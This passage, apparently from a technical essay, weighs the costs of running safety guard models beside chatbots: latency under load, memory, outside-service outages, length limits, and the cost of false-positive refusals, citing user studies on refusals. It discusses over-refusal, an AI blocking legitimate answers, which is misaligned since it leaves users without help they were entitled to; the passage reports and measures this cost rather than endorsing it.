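Published latencies often come from guards that handle one request at a time or from simulations, such as SentGuard's 36 ms. A busy service can be much slower. *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) measured a small guard with 147 million parameters on one Nvidia A100 processor.

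| Condition | Requests per second | Typical latency | Latency that 1% of requests exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request at a time | 51 | 20 ms | – |
| Many requests at once | 194 | 480 ms | 900 ms |

Throughput rose nearly fourfold, but the typical wait rose 24-fold. The software handles more requests by grouping them into batches of up to 64, and each request waits for its own batch and for the batches ahead of it. In the second row, the processor is probably near its limit. An operator who wants short waits has to leave some capacity idle, which raises the cost per check.

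Pal and colleagues tested Uber's guard at 5 to 50 requests per second. Its median latency stayed between 19 and 25 ms, and 90% of checks finished within about 61 ms. The guard stayed fast partly because its processor was never more than 65% busy. As the load rose, the slowest 1% of checks went from taking at least 77 ms to at least 104 ms, passing Uber's 100 ms target at 30 requests per second. The guard checks both the user's message and the agent's answer, so if slow checks occur independently, about 2% of exchanges include at least one of these slowest checks.

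These times exclude network delay. Uber also tried models hosted by OpenAI and Anthropic, but the round trip to an outside service took too long to meet the 100 ms target consistently. Such a delay matters less for a single check at the end of a four-second answer than for a check after every sentence.

A smaller guard model can save little time while rejecting many more legitimate requests. In Uber's comparison of models, Qwen2.5-3B had a median latency of 81 ms, compared with 95 ms for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that Uber chose. But the smaller model approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests, while the larger one approved at least 99%. The chosen model's median latency was much lower in the load test, so the two tests evidently used different setups.

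A guard can explain its verdict without delaying the answer. *Protect* (2025) describes a guard that outputs its verdict before its explanation, with a median time to verdict of 65 ms for text. The software acts on the verdict immediately and stores the explanation when it arrives.

### Memory for a second model

An operator that hosts its own guard has to keep it in a processor's memory even when few requests arrive. The formula leaves out this fixed memory requirement. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) compares guards on an Nvidia H100, which typically has 80 GB of memory. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier, used between 1 and 2 GB and took about 9 ms per input. GuardReasoner, which generates reasoning before its verdict, used up to 78 GB, although the serving software may have reserved some of that without needing it.

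A model that does little computation per token can still need a lot of memory. Uber's guard uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, which keeps it fast, but all 30 billion have to be loaded. At one byte each, they take up about 30 GB.

A guard built into the chatbot needs far less. Like a probe, the one in *PGuard* (2026) reads the chatbot's internal numbers and has to be built separately for each chatbot model. Its weights took between 0.03 and 0.41 GB per processor, and its working memory added up to 3.1 GB in the larger of two versions. It reduced the chatbot's output speed by at most 2.3%.

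### Dependence on an outside service

Renting a guard saves the operator the memory needed to run one, but adds another service that can fail. If the chatbot and the guard are each available 99.9% of the time, fail independently and are both required, the system is available 99.8% of the time. The operator also has to decide in advance whether to deliver answers unchecked when the guard doesn't respond, which removes the protection, or to withhold them, which makes the chatbot unavailable too.

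Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* still carries an apology for one such interruption, during which customers lost access to the earlier Claude Fable 5. A service can also close permanently, as Perspective soon will, and the operator then has to choose a new monitor, set new thresholds and repeat the testing.

To keep its latency predictable, Uber's guard rejects prompts above a length limit without running the model. These prompts made up 2.1% of production traffic. Uber reports that the guard wrongly blocks less than 1% of legitimate interactions, so an operator who blocked every overlong prompt could lose more legitimate requests to the length limit than to the guard's mistakes.

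### What a false alarm costs

The largest omission may be the users who leave after an unnecessary refusal. No one seems to have counted them, but two studies measured how people react to refusals. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were less satisfied with refusals than with hallucinations (confident but false answers). Where refusals were rare, adding an explanation raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, still a low score. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that direct refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial compliance the least negative. These results favour removing the insult from a useful draft over blocking the draft.

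An operator can include this loss in the formula by adding the share of answers blocked by mistake, multiplied by the value of a lost answer. At Fable 5.2's prices, a replacement costs about 1.9 cents. If the operator loses more than that when a user gets a refusal instead of a good answer, regenerating is cheaper than blocking, provided the replacement is usable. A service that gives a million answers a day, with a 5% false-positive rate, would replace about 50,000 good answers a day for roughly $960, compared with $16,000 to generate the original million.

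The replacement can come from a cheaper model. Anthropic does something similar with Fable 5.2, sending many of the queries that its cybersecurity and biology safeguards flag to a less capable Claude model. Claude Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token as Fable 5.2, so using it for replacements would halve the cost of regeneration. For most toxic answers, this would probably reduce the quality of the replacement only slightly, since a chatbot rarely needs its most capable model to answer an ordinary question politely.
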